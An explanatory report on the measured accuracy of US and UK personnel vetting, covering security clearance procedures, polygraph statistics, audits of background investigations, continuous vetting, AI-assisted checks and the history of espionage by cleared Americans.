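# The measured reliability of personnel vetting, security clearances and lie detection

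## What does personnel vetting try to establish, and how can its accuracy be measured?

Personnel vetting means checking people, before and during their employment, to judge whether an organisation can trust them with access to secrets, weapons or money. Governments vet soldiers, civil servants and contractors, while banks and shops vet staff who handle cash. The best-known outcome is a security clearance, an official decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Vetting aims to keep out insiders, people who use their authorised access to cause harm. Lie detection, with or without a machine, is one of its tools. The United States runs the largest clearance system and has published the most research on vetting, so most of the evidence is American.

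An American intelligence agency offers an engineer a job on condition that she obtains a top secret clearance, which covers information whose disclosure could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants from the research organisation RAND, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues describe the steps. She fills in a long questionnaire about her life. An investigator compares her answers with credit, police and other records, and interviews her and people who know her. The agency may add a psychological examination and a polygraph, an instrument that records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin response while an examiner asks questions. An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Most agencies do not use the polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement posts require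 it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). A shop hiring a cashier is more likely to use a written integrity test, with questions about theft and rule-breaking.

### Past conduct, present honesty, future loyalty

These methods address different questions: what the engineer has done, whether she is telling the truth about it now, and whether she will stay loyal once she has access. The agency cares most about her future loyalty, but most of the evidence in her file is about her past.

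American rules infer loyalty from a lack of evidence against it. Executive Order 12968 of 1995, quoted in the adjudicators' manual *Introduction to Adjudication*, calls for people whose history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States". Yet the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the criteria for every clearance decision, state that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Those indicators include supporting acts against the United States and putting another country's interests first. An adjudicator who finds none of them, and no other cause for concern, has found no reason for doubt, which is weaker than finding loyalty. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), writing that judging past conduct "is only an attempt to predict" what a person may do. A statement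 of vetting doctrine in the Federal Register (2021) repeats those words.

Accurate evidence about the engineer's past may not show whether she is honest. A clean police record means that no force recorded an offence. She could have a clean record and lie about a foreign friend, or have a drug conviction and disclose every detail of it. The guidelines treat deliberate falsification only as a warning sign that "may be predictive" of how someone will protect national security.

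Inferring future loyalty from honesty is harder. Suppose the engineer truthfully says at 28 that she has never passed a secret to anyone and has no wish to. A perfect lie detector would correctly clear her. At 40 she may have debts, a grievance against her employer and an offer from a foreign intelligence service. If she then decides to pass secrets, no test of honesty at 28 could have detected that intention, because she had not yet formed it.

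As a group, people who have broken one kind of rule may still break others more often than their colleagues do. Testing this requires following people over time. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists advising the American government, looked for support for such links in the polygraph literature. Agencies were using answers about past drug use, for example, to judge whether an applicant would later reveal classified information. The committee found neither a stated theory connecting the two nor appropriate evidence for one.

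The kind of question also matters. A specific-incident test asks about one known event, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" A screening test asks about any wrongdoing, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" The National Research Council pointed out that it is usually clear what would make an answer to the first question true. But an honest employee who is asked the second may remember carrying a badly wrapped report down a corridor and wonder whether that counts as revealing it.

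### Reliability and validity

In everyday speech, calling a test "reliable" usually means both that it gives the same result each time and that the result is right. Researchers use "reliability" only for getting the same result on repetition, and "validity" for measuring what the test claims to measure.

The National Research Council illustrated the difference between reliability and accuracy with an airport X-ray machine. The machine is reliable if it picks out the same objects when a bag goes through twice, when a different operator looks at the image, or when the bag is turned over. It is accurate if the objects it picks out are the dangerous ones, so a machine that flagged umbrellas every time would be reliable but not accurate.

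Low reliability does limit validity, because two examiners who disagree about the same person cannot both be right. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the National Research Council describes, six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of 15 people who had committed a mock crime and 15 who had not. Each interpreter rated, on an eight-step scale, how confident they were that each person was guilty. If the same step had been the cutoff for guilt for all six, the most cautious interpreter would have accused 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

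Validity has two parts. Criterion validity, or accuracy, is how well a method's results match the facts in the cases studied. Construct validity is the support a method gets from a tested explanation of why it works. An X-ray operator who knows how materials absorb radiation has grounds for confidence about a bomb in a shape nobody has tried before, which a good score on last year's bags would not provide by itself. This matters in vetting because the people it most needs to find have reason to try new ways to evade it.

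### The measures of accuracy

Most measures of accuracy come from counting four groups: guilty people whom the test flags (true positives), innocent people whom it flags (false positives), guilty people whom it clears (false negatives) and innocent people whom it clears (true negatives). In a hypothetical case from the National Research Council, a polygraph examiner tests 10,000 criminal suspects, of whom 5,000 are guilty. The test flags 4,000 of the guilty and 800 of the innocent.

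| Measure | Formula | Among the 10,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | guilty people ÷ everyone tested | 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50% |
| Sensitivity | guilty people flagged ÷ all guilty people | 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | innocent people cleared ÷ all innocent people | 4,200 ÷ 5,000 = 84% |
| Positive predictive value | guilty people flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 4,000 ÷ 4,800 = 83% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) | 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 5 |

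Sensitivity, the share of guilty people a test catches, is easily confused with positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are guilty. An official reviewing a failed test wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate as well as on the test and falls steeply when offenders are rare.

The likelihood ratio is the number by which a result multiplies the odds of guilt, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The suspects start at even odds, and a flag with a ratio of 5 raises the odds of guilt to 5 to 1, which is the 83 percent in the table. If other evidence had put the odds at 1 to 10, the same flag would raise them to 5 to 10, or a one-in-three chance of guilt.

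All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score at which an examiner calls someone deceptive. For one hypothetical test, the National Research Council compares a "friendly" threshold, which catches 50 percent of liars and falsely accuses 12 percent of truthful people, with a "suspicious" one, which catches 88 percent and falsely accuses 50 percent. The test's ability to tell liars from truthful people is the same at both thresholds. Choosing between them is a policy decision about which mistake is worse, and the committee found little awareness of this among the agencies it met.

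To compare tests independently of that decision, researchers plot the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people accused at every possible threshold, and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The test with the two thresholds above has an AUC of 0.80, and the one in the table has an AUC of 0.90.

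Two other measures appear often in psychology.

- The validity coefficient is the correlation, *r*, between a test score and the later conduct it should predict. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Suppose half of a workforce later steals and a test flags half of the workforce. An *r* of 0.20 then means that 60 percent of the flagged employees steal, against 40 percent of the rest.
- The standardised effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). If liars average 55 on some scale, truth-tellers average 50 and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.5. The variant *g* adds a small correction for small samples.

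If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.64, and an AUC of 0.80 requires a *d* of about 1.2.

The percentage of correct calls is the most familiar measure of accuracy, but it is a poor one, because in a workforce with hardly any spies, an examiner who passes everybody is right almost every time without catching any of them. Leaving out inconclusive results distorts the figure further, since an examiner who gives no opinion on the hard cases can appear very accurate on the rest. The National Research Council found that in nine data sets from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of cases in which examiners gave no opinion ranged from zero to half.

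### Why vetting is hard to score

Each of these formulas requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who really lied or did wrong, which vetting seldom produces. An insider who is never caught stays in the records as a loyal employee, so the agency counts a mistaken approval as a correct one. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have behaved in the job. The harm that vetting is meant to prevent is also rare, so even a bad procedure yields few visible failures.

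An invented example shows the combined effect. An agency has 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom would betray it. Its vetting procedure is worthless because it rejects 5 percent of applicants by lottery. Over the following years, the agency catches 4 of the traitors it let in.

| Applicants | True number | What the agency's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, would have betrayed | 1 | 500 risks kept out (with the row below) |
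| Rejected, would have been loyal | 499 | |
| Cleared, betrayed, caught | 4 | 4 failures |
| Cleared, betrayed, never caught | 15 | 9,496 successes (with the row below) |
| Cleared, loyal | 9,481 | |

The agency can report from its own records that 99.96 percent of the people it cleared proved trustworthy, but it could have reported the same figure if it had cleared every applicant. The lottery stopped 1 traitor in 20, a sensitivity of 5 percent. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a rejection gives no information about whether the person is a traitor.

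An agency that turns away a suspicious applicant doesn't find out whether its suspicion was right, unlike an airport officer, who can open a suspicious bag. The agency could partly address this by keeping the test scores of everyone it hires, including those who only just passed, and checking whether the lower scorers commit more security violations. The National Research Council recommended this kind of comparison for polygraph tests of applicants and knew of no study that had made it.

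Even with good records, accuracy cannot be measured unless officials agree on what they are looking for. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's polygraph programme, 85 showed a "significant response" and then admitted minor lapses, such as "pillow talk" about work. Some officials took this as proof of high accuracy. The National Research Council replied that if the test is a search for spies, all 85 were false positives, assuming that none had hidden anything worse. If it is a search for any breach, they were true positives, but every colleague who passed despite a similar lapse was a false negative. The Council's committee had heard many times that almost everyone with a clearance has at least one such lapse. Only equally hard questioning of people who had passed could show whether the test had distinguished the 85 from their colleagues.

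Researchers work around the lack of ground truth in two main ways. In a laboratory, they can tell some volunteers to commit a mock theft, so they know who is lying, but the volunteers risk little compared with a spy. Field studies use real cases, where the stakes are higher but the truth is uncertain. These studies often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and a suspect who fails a polygraph faces harder questioning and is more likely to confess. A guilty suspect who passes may go home without confessing, so the case never enters the study. Leaving out these errors makes the test look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council judged that both kinds of study tend to overstate accuracy in real use.

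The *Federal Personnel Vetting Performance Management Guidelines* (2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, call for measures of quality and outcomes as well as speed and cost. But none of the indicators in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), on the current reform of federal vetting, is a count of clearances that later proved to be mistakes. Most measure work done, such as days per case, investigations in hand (121,000), people enrolled in automated record checks, and the share of questionnaires sent back for errors (2.9 percent).

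The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the clearance process on its high-risk list in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of investigations. Even the simpler statistics are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that auditors checked 305 statistics from seven agencies, on matters such as how many people held clearances and how long decisions took, and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete.

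## How do background investigations work, and how often are they right?

No agency has published an error rate for background investigations. Auditors have checked whether investigators complete their files and measured how long investigations take. British inspectors have re-read several hundred vetting decisions, and researchers have tested a few of the warning signs that adjudicators rely on.

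### From the questionnaire to the decision

The engineer cannot apply for a clearance on her own, because an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her. Her questionnaire, Standard Form 86, covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Many of its questions cover the last seven or ten years.

The agency first runs quick checks of credit, identity, citizenship and police databases. Walsh and colleagues explain that if nothing worrying turns up, the agency may let the applicant start work on an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports that about 80 percent of workers start before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

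The quick checks behind interim clearances miss problems that full investigations find. In a 2017 letter, the Defense Department's security service told Congress about 486 contractor employees whom it had refused clearances that year. According to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a July 2026 article for a jobs board that reviewed the letter, the service had given 165 of them interim clearances, and 151 of those 165 had undisclosed problems that only the full investigation uncovered.

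For a Secret clearance, the full investigation consists mostly of record checks. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant and people who know her, such as colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out 142,800 at Top Secret level and 426,400 at Secret level, according to Overbaugh (2026), then the agency's acting director, in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*.

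An adjudicator assesses the resulting file against the thirteen national guidelines. Three cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The other ten cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct (which includes lying on the form), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts count against the engineer, for example, but less so if they came from a medical emergency and she is paying them off.

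The adjudicator then has to judge the "whole person". Jones lists nine factors from the federal regulation:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances
- how recent and frequent it was
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they acted voluntarily
- whether they have since reformed
- their motive
- whether someone could use the matter to coerce them
- how likely it is to happen again

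No formula combines these factors, so two careful adjudicators could weigh the same file differently. Under the regulation, any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

An applicant who faces refusal receives a written statement of reasons. A contractor's employee has 20 days to answer it and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Appeal procedures and deadlines vary by agency. Officials can also grant a conditional clearance when they think they can manage a specific risk, such as debt or drinking.

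### How many people agencies clear and refuse

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, and that 2,949,756 of them had it. ODNI has released no later edition. Jones quotes a GAO figure of about 5.4 million for the national security workforce in October 2022.

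Refusals are harder to count because ODNI blacked out the percentages in the 2019 edition of its report. The closest recent substitute Jones found comes from the Defense Department's adjudication office, which closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 percent. The total includes checks on people already cleared and cases unrelated to clearances, so 0.22 percent is not an applicant's chance of being refused.

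The most recent denial rates for named agencies are from fiscal 2015. The CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1 percent, and the FBI and the State Department 0.1 percent each. To explain the difference, ODNI said that the FBI and the State Department may drop unsuitable applicants earlier and not record them as clearance denials. A low denial rate may therefore reflect good applicants, lenient adjudicators, or earlier screening that removes unsuitable applicants without recording a denial.

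Finances were the most common reason for denial in the one published breakdown, which covers 486 contractor denials in 2017. Of these, 378 cited finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drugs, 63 criminal conduct and 33 foreign influence, and some cited several reasons. Mental health, which worries many applicants, almost never decides a case by itself. In about 2.36 million actions between 2012 and 2018, the Defense Department's adjudicators denied or revoked 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone.

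The government has better figures on speed. The table gives averages from the Performance Accountability Council for 2026.

| Stage | High risk, including Top Secret | Moderate risk, including Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start (April–June) | 24 days | 11 days |
| Background investigation, all cases (April–June) | 82 days | 57 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent of cases (January–March) | 148 days | 85 days |

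A year earlier, the whole process took 206 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, against a goal of 114, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA also fell, from 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, before rising again. Comparisons with earlier years need care because GAO found that a calculation error at DCSA had made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024.

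### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five to ten years. Trouble that began a year after one investigation could go unnoticed until the next unless the person or a colleague reported it. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, automated checks run throughout a person's service. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

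The system searches for new entries in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. A match produces an alert, which security staff review. They may close it, ask the person for an explanation or order a follow-up investigation. Cleared people must report certain changes themselves and update their questionnaire every five years.

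All national security staff were in the system by early 2025, according to the council's figures in GAO's *Federal Workforce*. Enrolment of people in other positions of public trust has been slower and stood at 54 percent in mid-2026. Czyz reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Another article from the same jobs board, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, calculates that in late 2025 about 1.13 alerts per quarter gave officials new information for every hundred people enrolled, and adds that the volume of alerts had begun to fall.

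An alert is evidence that something appeared in a person's record. The council does not report how many alerts end in a lost clearance or how many prove to be mistakes, and its counts do not measure what the system misses. The engineer who at 40 has debts, a grievance and an offer from a foreign intelligence service would probably set off an alert if she stopped paying her debts. Her grievance would not appear in any of the seven categories, and neither would the offer if she kept quiet about it.

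Finding a problem also helps only if someone acts on it. DCSA's follow-up investigations of alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026. In September, contractors complained to a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts were blocking employees from moving to new posts, ExecutiveGov reported. Some people with open alerts were still working in trusted positions, according to ClearanceJobs. Also in September, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The department disputed this, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had gone for years without appropriate vetting.

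The computer system meant to support all this was due in 2019, and the Defense Department now aims to finish it in fiscal 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones through fiscal 2024 and projects another $2.2 billion. Overbaugh told Congress that weak leadership and oversight had "allowed DCSA to fail". In mid-2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated the reform's progress as "poor" on managing risk and "fair" on speed.

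### What audits of the files have found

GAO has checked whether investigators collect everything the rules require. For *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2009), its auditors drew a sample from about 3,500 Top Secret investigations on which the Defense Department had based favourable decisions in July 2008. They estimated that 87 percent of the reports lacked at least one required document, most often proof of employment. Adjudicators had approved these people without the required evidence, but a missing employment record does not make a decision wrong, and most of them were presumably trustworthy.

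The best-known failure involved USIS, then the largest contractor for federal background investigations. Its staff were supposed to review each finished investigation before sending it to the government. In a 2014 civil complaint, the Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had skipped this review in at least 665,000 cases, about 40 percent of its total, and had certified the work as complete to get paid sooner. Employees called this "dumping". USIS settled in 2015 without admitting liability, giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. The government had relied on USIS to certify the quality of its own work, and the case was brought by a whistleblower inside the company rather than prompted by a federal audit.

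A background file can be complete and still be misleading. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, held a Secret clearance from his earlier service in the Navy. In 2004, police in Seattle had arrested him for shooting out the tyres of a car. His background report mentioned the arrest but said that he had deflated the tyres, and it didn't mention a gun. The investigator had used court records and never obtained the police report. With that report, the adjudicator would have known about the gun, but might still have made the same decision.

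These audits examine the investigation. To test the decision itself, a second qualified person must read the same file, and American agencies do not appear to publish how often two adjudicators agree. The closest published exercise is *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service* (2022) by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The Home Secretary requested the inspection after a serving police officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021.

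HMICFRS inspectors read 725 vetting files and agreed with most of the decisions to grant clearance. They called the decision "questionable at best" in 131 cases, or 18 percent. Those cases involved officers and staff with criminal records, suspected offences, large debts or relatives in organised crime, and some who had given the vetting unit false or incomplete information. In many of these cases, the vetting unit knew the worrying facts and cleared the person anyway.

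In reply, the National Police Chiefs' Council (2022) said that inspectors had agreed with a higher share of vetting decisions, 90 percent, which would leave about 70 that they thought wrong. In the rest of the 131, the inspectors could presumably accept the outcome but not the reasoning or the safeguards. Both figures measure disagreement between professionals, not how many of the 131 later did harm or how many people with spotless files did.

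Vetting seems to have improved since. Professional Security's *inspectorate on police vetting cases of concern* reports that inspectors later reviewed 300 files and found 13 cases of concern, in six of the ten forces sampled. One applicant was connected to an organised crime group, and several partners had accused another of domestic abuse. The fall from 18 percent to 4 percent is encouraging but inexact, because the later exercise covered fewer files and may have used a different threshold. HMICFRS's *Annex to Home Secretary's letter* describes that exercise as a rapid review and concludes that forces had "undoubtedly improved", though not all had made acceptable progress.

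### Do the warning signs predict misconduct?

Even a flawless investigation is useful only if the facts it gathers help predict future conduct. The obvious test would be to compare the later conduct of people who were cleared with that of people who were refused. No published study appears to have done this, and ODNI is not close to trying. Its officials told GAO that they use the data they collect to assess progress only on timeliness.

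Research outside the clearance system supplies some of the missing evidence. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura examined how long an old arrest helps predict a new one. They followed the records of about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 for 25 years. For each year a person went without a new arrest, they compared the risk of one with the arrest rate of the general population at the same age.

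The risk of another arrest was high at first and then fell steadily. Among people first arrested at 18, it fell to the level of the general population after 3.8 years for burglary, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 7.7 years for robbery. A recent arrest therefore predicts further arrests, which is good support for the adjudicators' rule of considering how recent an offence was. The study also implies that a single robbery arrest at 18 is little help in predicting whether a 30-year-old with a clean record since then will be arrested again. But it measured only ordinary crime that came to the attention of the police, so it cannot show whether people with old offences are more likely to mishandle secrets.

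The American armed forces sometimes admit people whom their usual rules would exclude, which comes closer to the missing experiment. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader followed 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009, some of whom had needed a waiver for a criminal record. Recruits with felony-level records were no more likely than others to leave because of poor performance, and they were promoted faster and to higher ranks. They were slightly more likely to be discharged for committing an offence.

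A rule that excluded everyone with a felony record would have turned away many good soldiers and prevented few offences. But recruiters had examined each case and chosen the people who seemed to have reformed, so these recruits were not typical offenders. Their good service may show that individual review works, but it does not show that an employer could ignore criminal records.

The case for using financial records is weaker, although finances are the leading ground for refusal. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (2012), Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues compared employees' credit scores with their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors rated employees with better scores higher on job performance and on helping colleagues. The scores did not predict workplace deviance, such as theft and deliberate rule-breaking.

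That study cannot settle the question for clearances, because few of those employees had anything to sell to a foreign government, and a credit score is not the same as the unpaid debts an adjudicator examines. The guidelines treat debt as a possible motive for selling secrets, and how often money has been a motive has to be judged from the history of known spies. But there is much less evidence that debt is a sign of general untrustworthiness than that a recent arrest is.

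Defenders of vetting can argue that prediction is only part of its purpose. Vetting also deters some people with something to hide from applying, because they expect an investigator to find it. Other people are unsuitable on present facts, and an agency needs no study to reject an applicant who is lying about his identity or belongs to a criminal gang. According to ClearanceJobs, people refused a clearance over drugs in 2025 had usually hidden their use or said they meant to continue.

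The second part of this reply is sound, and the 151 contractors with undisclosed problems show that full investigations find things that quick checks miss. Deterrence is plausible too, but nobody has counted the people who were deterred from applying. Some of them may have been honest people who did not want to wait for months or discuss their debts with an investigator.

### Faster checks with AI

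DCSA now uses AI to speed up this work. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, who leads analytics and innovation at the agency, said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours" (Defense One, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). He described software that makes many "little tiny decisions" and passes the evidence to a senior analyst, who draws the conclusion. He did not say which AI systems the agency would use.

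An automated service called eVetting already adjudicates less complex cases without a manual review, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it by mid-2026. DCSA also plans to use automated rules to grant interim Secret clearances to eligible applicants while the full investigation continues.

Nehmer gave a figure for speed but not for accuracy, and DCSA does not appear to have published an accuracy figure. The agency could begin measuring accuracy by running the software on closed files in which investigators had found serious problems, then counting how many problems it missed and how many harmless facts it flagged. It would also need to test the analysts, since they may not notice what the software left out of a finished package of evidence. Comparing the software's conclusions with past human decisions would be easier, but software that matched them perfectly would repeat the adjudicators'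 mistakes.

A fair comparison also needs reliable figures for the process AI is replacing. GAO audited clearance statistics and found that one intelligence agency had reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors in one quarter, while its own case records contained 142. GAO (2026) reported in July that ODNI had still not addressed the problems with its data.

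## When and why did cleared Americans turn to espionage?

Agencies seldom learn which of their clearances were mistakes, but an espionage case can reveal one publicly. The Defense Department has collected such cases since the 1980s, and they are the best public evidence on whether spies were already a danger when officials cleared them. Most seem to have become a danger only after they were cleared.

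The collection exists because of John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes and sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. He recruited his brother, his son and a friend. He was arrested in 1985, a year in which a record eleven Americans were arrested for espionage. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then examined the Defense Department's security practices and found hardly any research to guide it. The department founded the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986 on the commission's recommendation.

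### The database and its four reports

PERSEREC's researchers built a database of Americans who had spied or tried to, using newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. It includes people who were convicted, as well as those who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them.

The first report, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people and compared groups such as volunteers and recruits. The second, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), raised the count to 150. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used 173 cases and grouped people by when they began spying, to see how espionage had changed. The latest report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig,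 2017), groups 209 people the same way. Of these, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

The 2017 report also widened the definition of espionage. Herbig defines classic espionage as passing controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. She added four types: leaking secrets to the public, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, breaking export controls on military technology, and stealing trade secrets for another country. Classic cases still make up 186 of the 209, but their share fell from about 95 percent in the first two periods to 78 percent in the last. The last group therefore includes people very unlike Walker, such as John Reece Roth, a 72-year-old physics professor who let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone project.

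The number of reported cases also depends on how willing the government is to prosecute. Reported cases doubled from the 1950s to the 1970s and doubled again in the 1980s. Wood and Wiskoff point out that the Carter administration decided in 1977 to prosecute spies aggressively, while earlier administrations had often avoided public trials. Some of the increase may therefore be due to more prosecutions rather than more spying.

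### Who had a clearance, and when they began

Of the 209 people, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. The share with a clearance fell from 75 percent in the first period to 55 percent in the last, partly because the newer types of case often involve unclassified information.

In 164 of the 186 classic cases, or 88 percent, an agency had at some point vetted and trusted someone who betrayed it. The spy held a clearance in 134 cases, used secrets from an earlier cleared job in 10, and worked with an accomplice who had access in 20.

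The most useful figure for judging vetting would be the time between a person's clearance and their first act of espionage. Herbig's tables do not include it, but they give the age at which people began spying, and 131 of the 209 were at least 30. In the most recent group, half were 40 or older and nobody was under 20. Age is a rough substitute, since a 45-year-old may have first been cleared the year before.

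Individual cases show how much the interval varies:

- Ariel Weinmann joined the Navy in 2003 and deserted in July 2005 with a stolen laptop full of classified files.
- Jim Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s and began selling secrets to Russia in 1994.
- Ben-Ami Kadish started work at an Army weapons centre in 1963 and passed documents to Israel from 1979.
- Robert Hoffman served in the Navy for 20 years, retired in 2011, and the next year gave submarine secrets to FBI agents posing as Russians.

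Herbig and Wiskoff write that "very few" people seek access to secrets in order to betray them, but give no exact share. Two clear exceptions are Edward Buchanan and Glenn Shriver. Buchanan was an Air Force trainee waiting for his clearance in 1985 when he offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union. Chinese intelligence officers paid Shriver $70,000 while he applied to the State Department, whose entrance examination he failed twice, and then to the CIA. Federal agents arrested him in 2010, after his CIA interviews but before he had seen any classified documents.

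Cuba was more successful. Its intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. The Cubans also told Walter Kendall Myers to find a Washington job with access to secrets, and he became a State Department analyst. Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years, and Myers and his wife Gwendolyn did so for about 30.

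### How they started, and how long they lasted

Of the 207 spies for whom Herbig has this information, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87, as Walker did with his ring, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57. An investigator who looked only for contact with foreign officials would have had little chance of spotting the volunteers in advance. Volunteers most often began by telephoning a foreign embassy or walking into one, even though the press had often reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies spies are most likely to approach.

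The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 people before they had passed anything on, and another 38 spied for less than a year. Many of these failures were in the 1980s, and they often involved young enlisted men who hoped to make money. But 56 people spied for five years or more. Spies recruited by foreign services were much more successful than those who were not. In the 2002 report, all but one of the recruited spies passed information.

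The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37 percent in the first period to 18 percent in the last, which Herbig calls "heartening". Some of that fall is only apparent, because a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the most careful recent spies may still be at work. If the FBI catches them, the figure for the last period will rise.

Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection. The rest include confessions, telephone taps and offers to sell secrets. These figures are weak evidence, because the authorities protect their methods and sometimes release vague or doctored accounts. They also don't show what first drew attention to a spy, since investigators usually put people under surveillance because they already suspect them.

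Routine vetting has a poor record of catching people who are already spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who were screened again while they were spying and kept their clearances, and they note that the system was not designed to detect espionage in progress. A polygraph test in 1995 helped expose Nicholson, but Montes and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed theirs.

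### Motives

PERSEREC's coders assigned each person a main motive, and secondary ones where the evidence suggested them. They worked from published accounts, not interviews. Herbig warns that spies tend to describe their motives in flattering terms after an arrest. The table counts each person once, by sole or main motive.

| Main motive | What it covers | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
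|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Greed, debt or financial need | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalty | Putting another country or cause before the United States | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | Resentment, usually over treatment at work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | Wanting to please a lover, relative, friend or handler | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | Blackmail or threats | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | Excitement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
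| Recognition | Wanting status or influence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for about half of all the spies. Its share rose from 44 percent in the first period to 63 percent in the 1980s, then fell to 37 percent. Divided loyalty became nearly as common a motive after 1990.

This change looked larger in Herbig's 2008 report, which found that 57 percent of recent spies with a single motive had acted from divided loyalty and only 7 percent for money. But the 7 percent was one person, so the comparison rested on about 14 people. By 2017 the recent group included 22 people with a single motive, nine of whom had acted from divided loyalty and seven for money. Part of the remaining rise comes from the wider definition, which brought in more people working secretly for a country they felt attached to. Herbig suggests that part of it is also real, because it has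 become easier to keep up ties abroad and more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs.

Secondary motives also changed. The number of people motivated partly by a wish to please someone rose from 6 in the first group to 22 in the last, and the number motivated partly by a wish for recognition rose from 2 to 18. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, gave classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese student with whom he was having an affair. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he reported her under a man's name.

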